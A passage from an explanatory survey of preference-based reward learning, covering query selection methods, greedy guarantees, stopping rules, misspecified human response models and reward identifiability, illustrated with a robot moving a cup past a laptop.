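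IDRL is slow because every update of the plausible policies requires more training. The corridor experiments took about 40 hours with IDRL and two to three with the other methods. Updating the policies only once cut IDRL's time to 10 or 20 hours but raised the regret to 7.6 and 12. On eight standard movement tasks with a neural reward model, IDRL learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few. In a driving simulation, it was only slightly better than information gain.

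A reward learned this way may also be less useful in other environments. If the food robot later moves to a room where it can reach the pear, it will have to ask about the pear then. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best choice for a reward model that has to work in several environments.

### When information gain does worse than random

Information gain failed to beat random questions in the corridor and also in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, which deals with wearable devices such as exoskeletons. The device has to learn both the user's preferences and how its settings affect the user, for example how tiring they make a walk. For each question, the user tries a new setting for about two minutes and compares it with the previous one.

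The paper's own criterion, Boundary Lookahead, starts from a group of settings for which the user's preference is still hard to predict. For each candidate setting, the program simulates the likely outcome and the user's likely answer, updates both of its models as if these had happened, and checks how much uncertainty about the group would remain. It then tries the setting with the largest expected reduction, which favors questions whose answers help predict comparisons the user hasn't made.

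In tests with 30 simulated users and eight kinds of outcome, Boundary Lookahead needed 413 comparisons to reach 10 percent error, against 563 for information gain and 958 for random questions. Compared with random questions, it saved about 18 hours of wearing the device. Many of those comparisons were needed to settle close calls. On a test set without close calls, Boundary Lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 questions.

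The advantage of choosing questions by information gain rather than at random depended on the problem. It shrank as the researchers added more kinds of outcome, and with the largest number they tried, information gain needed more questions than random choice. Information gain was also worse than random choice at learning the easiest comparisons. The researchers think it tends to choose questions about remote regions, where the possible reward functions disagree only because there is hardly any data.

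Better predictions didn't always produce better behaviour. Boundary Lookahead chose about as well as information gain when the program could use any setting at the end, but it chose better when the researchers afterwards restricted the available settings in 210 different ways. They haven't yet tested any of this on people.

### Thinking more than one question ahead

All these methods are greedy, meaning they pick the best next question without planning the ones after it. Boundary Lookahead considers possible answers to the next question, but it doesn't plan further questions either. Chajewska and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores later questions and say that the full calculation is intractable.

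Boutilier objects that a greedy agent can miss a useful series of questions. The last row of the table is a small example. The robot assigns "careful" a probability of 76.6 percent. If the user picks the close route, that probability falls to 34.8 percent, just above the 33.3 percent at which the robot would switch. The robot therefore takes the wide route whatever the user answers, and the question has no value on its own. But if the user picks the close route twice, the probability falls to 8.0 percent and the robot does switch, which makes the two questions together worth 0.10 units. If asking each question subtracts 0.02 units, the robot should start asking, but a greedy robot won't.

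Boutilier's example has seven outcomes and seven decisions. Six of the outcomes form a ring. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes in the ring and dislikes the other four, but the agent doesn't know which two the user loves. Six of the decisions each lead to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability. The seventh decision always leads to the seventh outcome, which is safe and has a utility of about 0.75. An agent that found the right pair could get about 0.95.

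Suppose the agent asks about one outcome and learns that the user loves it. Two pairs are still possible, and betting on either has an expected utility of 0.725, so the safe choice is still better. Because no single answer can change the decision, the greedy agent asks nothing and makes the safe choice, even though two or three questions would have identified the pair.

This criticism fits an agent that stops as soon as no question has any value. Chajewska and colleagues' algorithm would continue because its expected loss is still 0.20, but it would have no basis for choosing between questions, since they would all have zero value.

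Boutilier's answer is to plan the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for planning when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the user's utility function. At each step, the agent either makes its decision, which ends the process, or pays a cost c(q) to ask a question. The value of holding belief P is

V(P) = max { max_d EU(d, P), max_q [ −c(q) + γ Σ_r Pr(r | q, P) V(P_r) ] }

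where P_r is the belief after answer r, and γ is a discount factor. Because V appears on both sides, a question gets credit for the good questions it makes possible. The same equation also determines when to stop, and it allows for wrong answers.

Solving for V is difficult because there are infinitely many beliefs. Boutilier approximated V with a quadratic function and improved it through repeated updates. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, this took about 3.3 hours on a 2002 computer. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, each update took about eight times as long. The agent does this computation before interacting with the user, then picks each question in a few hundredths of a second.

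On the seven-outcome problem, the planning agent asked the right questions. But Boutilier reports that, because the approximation was rough, the agent often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, and sometimes kept asking when it already had enough information to decide. A greedy agent with an exact score may be a better choice than a planner like this.

Wang and colleagues instead plan during the conversation, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. Before each question, the program simulates many possible continuations of the conversation, focusing on those that have looked promising so far. When its time runs out, it chooses the question whose continuations had the best average result. Every simulated answer requires a new posterior, so they needed their fast variational method. In their tests, the program reduced uncertainty more than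 the simpler rules they tested, given the same number of questions.

The program measures a question's worth by how much the answer reduces the variance of its belief, though, so it could plan several steps ahead and still ask about sugar. Its search also assumes that the user always picks the better option, although its belief updates allow for mistakes. It can't account for some questions being hard to answer.

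### The missing guarantee

Planning ahead matters less for some problems because greedy choice is already close to the best plan. Suppose the score is submodular, meaning that a question adds less to it when the agent has already asked others. If the agent also has to fix its list of questions in advance, picking them greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible score.

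An agent that uses each answer to choose the next question needs a stronger condition. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) provides one, which requires that a question's expected benefit never grows as answers come in. If this condition holds, the greedy agent again provably does nearly as well as the best plan.

Bıyık and colleagues claimed in 2019 that greedy information gain has a guarantee of this kind. Their proof relies on information gain being submodular, but submodularity gives the guarantee only for lists of questions fixed in advance. They withdrew the claim in the 2020 paper, writing that information gain is submodular but not adaptive submodular, and so has no theoretical guarantee.

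*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) also distinguishes between choosing questions before and after seeing answers, and concludes that greedy choice may not come within any constant factor of the best. According to *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), the commonly used scores don't meet the stronger condition. The paper generalises information gain so that researchers can use other measures of how alike two reward functions are, and restores the 63 percent guarantee for any measure that meets the condition. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) also has a 63 percent bound for greedy information gain, but gets it by assuming submodularity.

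*Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019) explains that volume removal has a proven guarantee. The guarantee is worth very little because it concerns only the volume removed. A robot that keeps showing two identical routes removes half of the remaining volume each time without learning anything. Volume removal is therefore the criterion to avoid, despite its proof. Greedy information gain lacks such a guarantee, so the case for it has to rest on experiments.

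### When to stop

Every question costs the user some time, and at some point the next answer isn't worth it. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost c(q) from the information gain, and their theorem says that the agent should stop if and only if

max_q [ information gain(q) − c(q) ] < 0

This is half right. If some question is worth more than its cost, asking it is better than stopping immediately. But a series of questions can be worth its cost even when no single question is, as a small counterexample that isn't in either paper shows.

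Suppose the user has one favourite place for the cup, and the robot considers eight places equally likely: four on the desk and four by the sofa. Finding the right one takes 3 bits. The robot can ask three questions, each at a cost of 1.2 bits:

- A: desk or sofa?
- B: which of these four places on the desk?
- C: which of these four places by the sofa?

A user whose favourite place is among the options always picks it. A user who always sits on the sofa doesn't care about the desk, so they answer B at random. Likewise, a user who always sits at the desk answers C at random.

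Question A has an expected information gain of 1 bit. For question B, the robot's uncertainty about the answer is 2 bits. The user's uncertainty is 0 for a desk user and 2 bits for a sofa user, or 1 bit on average, so B's expected gain is also 2 − 1 = 1 bit. C has the same expected gain. The penalty for asking each question exceeds its expected gain by 0.2 bits, so the robot stops asking under the rule.

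But suppose the robot asks A and the user answers "desk". Question B is now certain to make sense to the user, and its value rises to 2 bits. If the user answers "sofa", the same happens to C. Either way, the two questions yield 3 bits against a total penalty of 2.4 for asking them, a net gain of 0.6, so stopping was a mistake.

The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes all later questions are fixed in advance. It's correct for fixed lists, where asking A and B regardless of the answers yields 2 bits on average for 2.4, and asking all three yields 3 bits for 3.6. There is a net gain only when the robot uses the first answer to choose the second question. The greedy guarantee failed for the same reason, but the 2020 paper withdraws that guarantee while repeating the stopping theorem and its proof.

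The rule may still be a useful heuristic. Bıyık and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks, and it stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. However, they had first tuned the cost on 100 simulated users so that the rule would stop about when learning levelled off, and then tested it on 100 others. Outside a simulation, someone has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth, and there's no obvious way to decide that.

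The expected loss in Chajewska and colleagues' algorithm is a safer basis for stopping. It's the amount the agent would expect to gain from learning the user's utility function perfectly, so no series of questions can be worth more. After one "wide" in the cup example, the expected loss is 0.234 × 1 ≈ 0.23 units. If asking a single question would reduce utility by more than that, the robot can stop without planning ahead. If the reduction would be much smaller, the robot should at least check whether two questions together would change its route.

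## When users do not answer as the model assumes

In the cup example, the user followed the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and the robot used that same model to interpret the answers. Real users depart from the model in several ways. Some departures only slow the robot's learning, while others can lead it to conclude the opposite of what is true.

### The wrong β

Suppose the user picks the wide route and the robot assumes β = 5, although the true value is 1. Under that assumption, a fast user would make this choice about once in 150 times, so the robot's belief in "careful" jumps to 99.3 percent, compared with 76.6 percent under the true β. A real fast user with β = 1 picks the wide route 27 percent of the time, so the robot will often be almost certain that a fast user is careful. If the user picks the close route next, the belief drops to 0.7 percent. A robot that assumed too low a β would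 just need to ask more questions.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, show that assuming too high a β is the worse mistake. When a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most

exp(−β × reward lost by the choice)

where β is the value the agent assumes. A careful user who clicks on the close route by accident loses 2 units. The bound is 0.135 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 5, so one slip can all but eliminate the true hypothesis. If the person never slips, the true reward fits the answers at least as well as any other, whatever β the agent assumes.

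As a remedy, they tested measuring β beforehand. They gave a simulated person four known reward functions, collected five responses for each, and found the β that made those responses most probable. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five more responses. They did this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. When the person was very noisy, the fitted β gave much better results than the default of 1 and nearly the same as the true β.

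Without such data, Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing a low β. That's good advice for interpreting answers, but it can lead the agent to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one of their simulations, the person was very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1). An agent that assumed β = 1 for both underestimated how reliable the comparisons were, and most of the harm came from its choice of questions.

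Even when β is the same for every feedback type, the most informative type depends on the value of β. Demonstrations are best when the person is reliable, and comparisons are best when the person is noisy. A noisy demonstrator chooses among all possible trajectories and often picks one that reveals little. In a comparison, the agent can leave such trajectories out.

Fitting β can also help with some errors that aren't random. It improved the results for simulated people who were short-sighted or who cared too much about the most intense moment of an experience, though knowing the exact bias was often far better. It didn't help with those who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. Their best-fitting β changed from one reward function to the next, so a value measured on one task poorly predicted the best value for another.

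Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who gave comparisons and demonstrations through an interface that made demonstrating hard. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations, made little difference to the comparisons, and helped a great deal when the agent could choose between the two. The study is very small, and the method requires people to pursue a goal that the researcher assigns. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis avoid assigning a goal by inferring β together with the reward, but they then have to estimate both from the same answers.

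### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

The usual formula for comparisons adds up the reward inside each trajectory. Many systems show people short clips instead of complete trajectories, so the sum can leave out what matters most. Suppose one clip shows the arm swinging towards the laptop and ends just before it gets there. Another starts with the arm beside the laptop and shows it moving away. The first clip has the higher sum because it contains no bad moments, but most people would prefer the second.

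Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable effects,

regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from that state. With some plausible numbers for a careful user, the clips look like this:

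| Clip | V(start) | Reward in the clip | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the laptop | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Away from the laptop | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 1, the usual model gives a probability of 0.731 that the user prefers the first clip. The regret model, which applies the same S-shaped curve to the difference in regret, gives 0.119. The two models give the same probabilities for complete trips from the same starting point when actions have predictable effects, so the earlier calculations for the wide and close routes still hold.

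Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching participants the rewards in a delivery game and asking them to compare short clips of a van. They kept 1,812 answers from 50 people. On answers held out from the fitting, the regret model assigned a typical answer a probability of 57 percent, compared with 54 for summed reward and 50 for a coin flip. The improvement is modest, and both models predict people poorly. Even so, the regret model produced near-optimal behaviour more often when the agent learned from small sets of answers, while both models produced it with large sets.

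The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is doubtful in unfamiliar tasks. It also requires planning for every candidate reward, as the model for demonstrations does. But an agent can also go wrong by ignoring regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the case where people judge by regret but the agent reads their answers as sums of reward. The agent then learns how much worse each action is than the best available one and treats that as the reward. This learned reward may not transfer to another desk, where a different action may be best.

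Another option is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of bringing people's answers closer to a chosen model:

- Showing people the regret or summed reward of each clip worked for both models. It isn't practical, because computing these numbers requires the reward that the agent is trying to learn.
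- Training people to calculate one of the two numbers also worked for both models. However, only the regret training led to better learned rewards.
- Rewording the question brought answers closer to the model, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

When participants trained on one game and then answered questions about another, only the training in summed reward carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret, which is harder, and then learning a new game tired people out, and the participants trained in regret did report more trouble focusing. Brief training in regret may therefore not be enough to prepare people for a task whose reward is unknown.

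### Options the user never had

The agent also has to guess which options the user was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, bigger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

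The same error can reverse the robot's conclusion about the cup. Suppose the user can't reach far enough to demonstrate the wide route. Their real options are the close route and a route directly over the laptop, which is one unit faster than the close route but has one unit less clearance. They demonstrate the close route. Given those options, the robot's belief in "careful" should rise to 76.6 percent. But if the robot thinks they chose between the wide and close routes, the belief falls to 14.0 percent.

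Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on small maps with lava. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration available to them. The table shows the average reward lost compared with an agent that knew the real options. A negative number means the error happened to help.

| Robot's error | Was the best option really available? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
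| Adds imaginary options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds imaginary options | No | 0.23 |
| Both | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row. The large average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. Such losses can happen when the person picks the best of their own bad options and that option is the worst on the robot's list, as in the cup example. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's list with the robot's turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that errors of this kind cancel out on average, provided that the person would make the same choice from either list and that each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse.

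They suggest erring towards a long list of options. If the robot in the cup example had considered all three routes, its belief in "careful" would have fallen to 32.4 percent instead of 14.0, a smaller error. A long list doesn't help when the person never considers the best option. In another simulation, the person considered only trajectories that ended at the goal, although staying away from the goal would have avoided the lava altogether. The robot assumed that the person had rejected that option and learned a badly wrong reward. Most of the other lists in the experiments were random, so the averages don't show how often real people would cause each kind of error.

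### Tired users and changing minds

When the agent multiplies the probabilities of all the answers, it assumes fixed preferences and independent answers.

If the user gets tired and starts clicking at random, ten clicks split evenly between the two routes lower the robot's belief that the user is careful from 50 to 4.2 percent. The routes are closer in value for a fast user than for a careful one, so the robot takes inconsistent answers as a sign of a fast user.

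Wang and colleagues sensibly give fatigue as a reason to ask few questions. They also argue that a Bayesian method tolerates users' cognitive biases because no answer can rule out the true preferences. But this offers little protection, because after ten random clicks the robot will act as if "careful" were false even though it hasn't ruled it out.

Changing preferences cause a different problem, because the order of the answers has no effect on the final belief. Say the user picks the wide route three times in the morning and the close route three times in the afternoon, when they have a meeting to get to. The belief in "careful" ends at 13.2 percent, just as it would if the user were in a hurry in the morning and had time in the afternoon. Starting from even odds and using only the last three answers, the robot would arrive at 0.4 percent in the first case and 97.2 percent in the second.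 An agent can therefore give old answers less weight. But somebody has to decide how quickly that weight falls, and an agent that discards evidence has to ask more questions, which tires the user.

The questions can also shape the answers. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. It also cites evidence that question order changes what people say about their values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to studies in which people changed their answers because they believed a system would learn from them, and conclude that answers are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences.

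If people partly form their preferences while answering, there may be no fixed reward for the agent to find. Wang and colleagues call their method "preference construction", but their model still assumes a fixed preference function and independent answers. Survey researchers often randomise the order of questions, which stops one order from biasing the results for a whole group. A robot with one user asks its questions in only one order, so randomising doesn't help it much.

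### Features the user overlooks

A user who sees both options on the screen may still attend to only part of what they show. A fast user who watches the gap between cup and laptop and forgets about time will pick the wide route with probability 0.731 instead of 0.269. If the robot sees that choice and assumes the user considered everything, it becomes more confident that the user is careful.

Merker and colleagues study this problem in an agent that starts with demonstrations and then asks for comparisons. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but forget about its distance from a person. The demonstrations then contain misleading evidence about that distance, and a standard Bayesian agent uses its first questions to correct it.

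Their method first sorts the features into three groups. A statistical test on the demonstrations separates the features that the user taught well from those the user neglected, and a language model picks out those irrelevant to the task.

It builds what Merker and colleagues call an informed prior. They summarise the belief from the demonstrations as a bell curve over the weights, then edit it separately for three groups of features. For well-taught features, the agent keeps the estimated weights and their uncertainty. For neglected features, it discards what the demonstrations suggested and treats all values as equally plausible. It pulls the weights on irrelevant features towards zero, more strongly the more often the language model labelled them irrelevant. Most of the uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so an agent that maximises information gain asks about those without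 further instruction.

The agent also tells the user what it's unsure about and asks them to focus on that when they compare the trajectories. To interpret the answers, it uses a response model with a separate β for each feature l:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βₗ wₗ (φₗ(A) − φₗ(B))))

For features outside the explanation, β is zero, as if they didn't exist.

In simulation, a robot arm carried either a utensil past a stove or coffee past a laptop, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two of the four relevant features. Merker and colleagues scored each method by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest. Averaged over 20 combinations of neglected features, the informed prior scored 13.0 percent higher than the standard method after 5 questions and 11.3 percent higher after 10. The largest gain was 30.8 percent, after 4 questions in the stove scene, when the teacher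 neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so discarding the misleading evidence produced much of the benefit.

Explanations had mixed results in simulation. When the teacher had neglected one feature, adding explanations to the informed prior helped at first, but the score then declined. Adding them to the standard method lowered its long-run score, even when they included exactly the right features.

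The cup example shows why. If the robot asks the user to consider only clearance, a careful user picks the wide route with probability 0.953 and a fast user with probability 0.731. The answer "wide" then raises the belief in "careful" to just 56.6 percent, because it gives no information about how the user balances clearance against time. Merker and colleagues also limit the length of the weight vector, so as the weight on the neglected feature grows, the others have to shrink, and no answers correct them. The researchers suggest widening the explanation as the agent learns, but leave this to future work.

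They also tested the method on 12 people in the coffee scene, with and without the informed prior and with and without explanations. Participants learned four objectives, such as keeping the mug upright and staying away from the laptop, and answered 10 questions per task. The informed prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both improved it further. Participants found questions with explanations easier to answer and understand, and their average workload rating fell from about 25 to 17 out of 100. But when they ranked the versions, they didn't significantly prefer the ones with explanations. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

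The study gave the robot the correct list of neglected features and used demonstrations from a simulated teacher that ignored one feature. It therefore shows that people can make good use of such explanations, but not that a robot can work out what a real teacher overlooked. In simulation, the robot sometimes mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one and discarded good evidence. The study also stopped at 10 questions, so it can't show whether explanations eventually hold back learning from real people too.

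### How much damage can a small error do?

Better models will reduce these errors but won't remove them all, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines which errors the standard models of demonstrations tolerate, but it treats two rewards as either equivalent or not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how wrong the learned reward is. Their distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the orders are opposite. They assume that the agent sees the person's complete policy, so none of the error they measure comes from a lack of data.

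| What the agent gets wrong | Worst-case error in the reward |
|---|---|
| β, by any amount | None |
| The discount factor, by any amount | At least 0.5 |
| How actions change the state, by any amount | At least 0.5 |
| The person's policy, by a small amount | No guarantee below 1 |

The first row is consistent with the jump to 99.3 percent because the distance ignores the scale of the reward. With unlimited answers, a robot that assumes β = 5 would see a careful user pick the wide route 88.1 percent of the time and conclude that the gap in reward is 0.4 instead of 2, so it would get the scale wrong but still rank the routes correctly. A wrong β is harmful when answers are few, or when the robot can't rescale the reward because its hypotheses are fixed.

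The discount factor is different because some changes to a reward do not affect behaviour. One such change assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the person discounts by γ, the additions cancel along every trajectory except for a constant, so the person behaves as before. If the agent assumes a slightly different γ, the additions don't quite cancel. For example, if Φ is 1,000 for one state and γ is off by 0.01, each visit to that state leaves a difference of 10.

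Two rewards can therefore produce the same behaviour in the person but rank policies in nearly opposite orders under the agent's γ. The agent can infer only one reward from that behaviour, and that reward must be at least about 0.5 away from one of the two. Errors in the discount factor are also likely in practice. Skalse and Abate note that estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and psychologists often find that people don't discount by a constant factor.

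These are worst cases over very large sets of rewards. An agent that learns weights for clearance and time has no Φ(s) to adjust, so the proof may not apply to it. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the candidate rewards could help, but only if the true reward is among those that remain. The results also concern demonstrations, so they don't show that comparisons between complete trips are equally fragile.

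Their longer follow-up, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), combines these results with earlier ones and extends them to wider classes of behaviour. It also reviews attempts to make the models more accurate. In experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, wrong models of human bias led to large errors in the inferred reward, but these errors shrank as the models improved. This finding is more encouraging than the theorems, under which a tiny error in the model can be as harmful as a big one.

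### Can behaviour separate wants from biases?

One might hope that an agent could learn the user's biases from the same data as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can never be enough. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. Their argument goes like this:

1. The agent observes only behaviour. To be generous, assume that it can predict what the person will do in every situation.
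2. Any reward function fits that behaviour if it comes with a suitable planner. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the behaviour that the agent observed.
3. The agent therefore needs a reason to prefer some explanations over others. The usual choice in science is simplicity, which they measure by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward.
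4. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. Another is that the person's only goal is to do exactly what they do. Given any other explanation, a few extra lines of code are enough to turn it into one of these.
5. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. A person who competently pursues a goal looks the same as one who wants the opposite and always fails.
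6. The explanation that we would consider reasonable is more complicated. It has to specify how strong each bias is and in which situations.

It follows that a preference for simplicity won't lead the agent to the reasonable explanation, however much behaviour it sees. In the cup example, these three users would give identical answers for ever:

| What the user wants | How the user chooses | Probability of picking "wide" |
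|---|---|---|
| Weights 3 and −1 (careful) | Usually the better route (β = 1) | 0.881 |
| Weights −3 and 1 | Usually the worse route (β = −1) | 0.881 |
| Nothing | By habit | 0.881 |

A user's answer is also behaviour, so an agent that asks users what they want still has to make assumptions about how their answers relate to their preferences. If a user says "I want to keep the laptop dry", the agent has to assume that they generally say what they mean.

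Steps 2 and 5 are hard to dispute. Step 4 depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that in any reasonable language, operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Step 6 is the least secure, and they present it as a conjecture. They cite disagreement about what counts as rational and the lack of a simple theory after centuries of work. But the second row of the table is a problem even if step 6 is false, because choosing the simpler explanation doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite.

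Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about people. We constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and we often agree, so we must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. The Boltzmann model with a positive β makes one such assumption, that people tend to choose what is better for them, which rules out the second row. A weaker assumption would be that people are roughly rational, leaving the agent to learn the details of their biases. Shah and colleagues tried to learn a model of bias from data in 2019, but according to Skalse and Abate they ran into significant practical difficulties.

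The agent can also look for evidence about the bias when it already knows the goal, as in the calibration tasks that Ghosal and colleagues used. If a researcher asks someone to keep the cup away from the laptop and they usually manage it, they don't have a β of −1. This approach also requires assuming that the person adopted the assigned goal and that they plan in the same way when the goal is their own. The simulated optimists, whose best-fitting β changed with the reward, show how the second assumption can fail.

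## What one kind of feedback leaves undetermined

An agent can have the right response model and unlimited answers and still not know what its user wants. Suppose the user in the cup example is careful, with a weight of 3 on clearance and −1 on time. The robot knows that β is 1, but it now considers every possible pair of weights instead of just "careful" and "fast". It asks the user to choose between the wide and close routes thousands of times, and the user picks the wide one 88.1 percent of the time. From this the robot can infer that the gap in reward between the routes is 2. But the gap is the sum of the two weights, so weights of 2 and 0 or 10 and −8 would fit the answers just as well as 3 and −1.

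### The feasible reward set

All the weights that still fit make up the feasible reward set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward:

| Feedback | Rewards that remain feasible |
|---|---|
| One error-free choice of ξ₁ over ξ₂ | Those with R(ξ₁) ≥ R(ξ₂) |
| The user picks ξ₁ with frequency q (Boltzmann, β = 1) | Those with R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂) = log(q / (1 − q)) |
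| The demonstrator acts optimally | Those for which no policy beats the demonstrator's |
| The demonstrator loses at most t | Those for which no policy beats it by more than t |

The feasible set for several pieces of feedback is the overlap of their individual sets, so more feedback can only shrink it.

Under the Boltzmann model, a single click rules out no rewards, so the result in the second row requires repeating the same question many times. With more answers, the posterior concentrates on the feasible set. Within that set it keeps the proportions of the prior, because all the rewards there assign the same probability to any given answer. If the prior makes weights of 3 and −1 twice as likely as 10 and −8, the posterior still will after a million answers.

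Here the robot can solve the problem with a different comparison. The middle route from earlier has 0.8 units more clearance than the close route and takes 0.5 units longer. The user prefers it 87.0 percent of the time, so the gap is 1.9. The robot now has two equations, w₁ + w₂ = 2 and 0.8w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1.9, and only w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 satisfy both. According to *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), this works in general if the feature differences in the questions cover every direction in which the weights can vary. If β is unknown, the agent also needs a rule to fix the scale of the weights.

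More feedback of the same type removes this kind of ambiguity. Another kind survives every question of that type that the agent could ask.

### Equivalent rewards

Some of the remaining ambiguity is only a matter of notation. Amin and Singh (2016) call it representational in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, if four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a person will behave exactly the same with either set of rewards.

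Dividing by 3 is an example of positive scaling, which never changes which of two options is better. (It can still change the decision of an agent that averages over several hypotheses with different scales.)

Subtracting 1 is a constant shift, and its effect can depend on whether it applies to each trajectory's total or to every step. Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, as *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) notes, so adding the same number to every trajectory's total has no effect. Adding a number to every step is harmless in Amin and Singh's setting because their agent acts for ever and collects the extra reward whatever it does. The robot's deliveries end, and a longer trip would collect the extra reward more often. If we add 2 per unit of time to the fast user's reward, the weight on time rises from −2 to 0, and the wide route goes from 1 unit worse to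 1 unit better.

The third change, called potential-based shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. This is the same term that made errors in the discount factor so harmful. Suppose there is no discounting, and Φ is 5 when the arm is beside the laptop and 0 everywhere else. The new reward function adds 5 when the robot brings the coffee to the laptop and subtracts 5 when it moves away, so the total reward for a complete trip doesn't change.

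Amin and Singh note that error-free demonstrations, however many, can't show that the demonstrator has any preferences at all, because every behaviour is equally good for a person who has none.

### What each kind of feedback can reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to the reward would leave the feedback unchanged, assuming unlimited data, a correct response model and a known β. The table leaves out rewards for events that can't happen, which no feedback reveals.

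| Kind of feedback | Changes it can't detect |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann comparisons of clips of any length | None |
| Boltzmann comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping, if Φ is the same at every starting point |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | The same, plus positive scaling and possibly others |
| Boltzmann demonstrations | All shaping, and redistribution between outcomes |
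| Optimal demonstrations | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal |

Clips are so good at revealing shaping because they can end anywhere. A clip that stops beside the laptop includes the bonus of 5 but not the later deduction that cancels it, so a user with the shaped reward would answer differently. But this assumes that people add up the reward inside the clip. If they judge clips by regret, as Knox and colleagues propose, their answers don't reveal shaping, because its effect on the clip's reward cancels its effect on the values of the first and last states.

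"Redistribution" concerns actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose moving a full cup quickly spills coffee one time in ten. One user loses 10 when coffee spills and nothing otherwise. Another doesn't mind spills but dislikes quick movements, and loses 1 every time. Both lose 1 on average, and demonstrations depend only on the average, so the two users would demonstrate the same behaviour. If the cup had a lid, the first user would want the robot to move quickly, but the second still wouldn't.

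Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever outcome probabilities differ between the old and new environments, a reward that fits all the demonstrations can have any average value in the new one. This particular ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on the action's outcome.

Much of the ambiguity in the table is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues conclude that all of these kinds of feedback except error-free comparisons are then enough to find an optimal policy.

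### What mistakes reveal

It may seem odd that a user who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't. The reason is that, in the Boltzmann model, the frequency of mistakes depends on how much is at stake:

β × gap = log(q / (1 − q))

where q is how often the user picks the better option. If q is 73.1 percent, then β times the gap is 1. At 88.1 percent it is 2, and at 95.3 percent it is 3. A user who never made mistakes would pick the better option every time in all three cases, so their answers to this question would reveal only the order.

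Measuring a gap this way takes many answers. With β = 1 and a true gap of 1, a hundred answers give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.23. With a gap of 5, the user picks the worse option about once in 150 answers. There is then about a 50% chance that a hundred answers contain no mistakes, which would leave the robot with no upper limit on the gap. The robot could measure a large gap better in smaller steps, using routes whose values lie between those of the original two.

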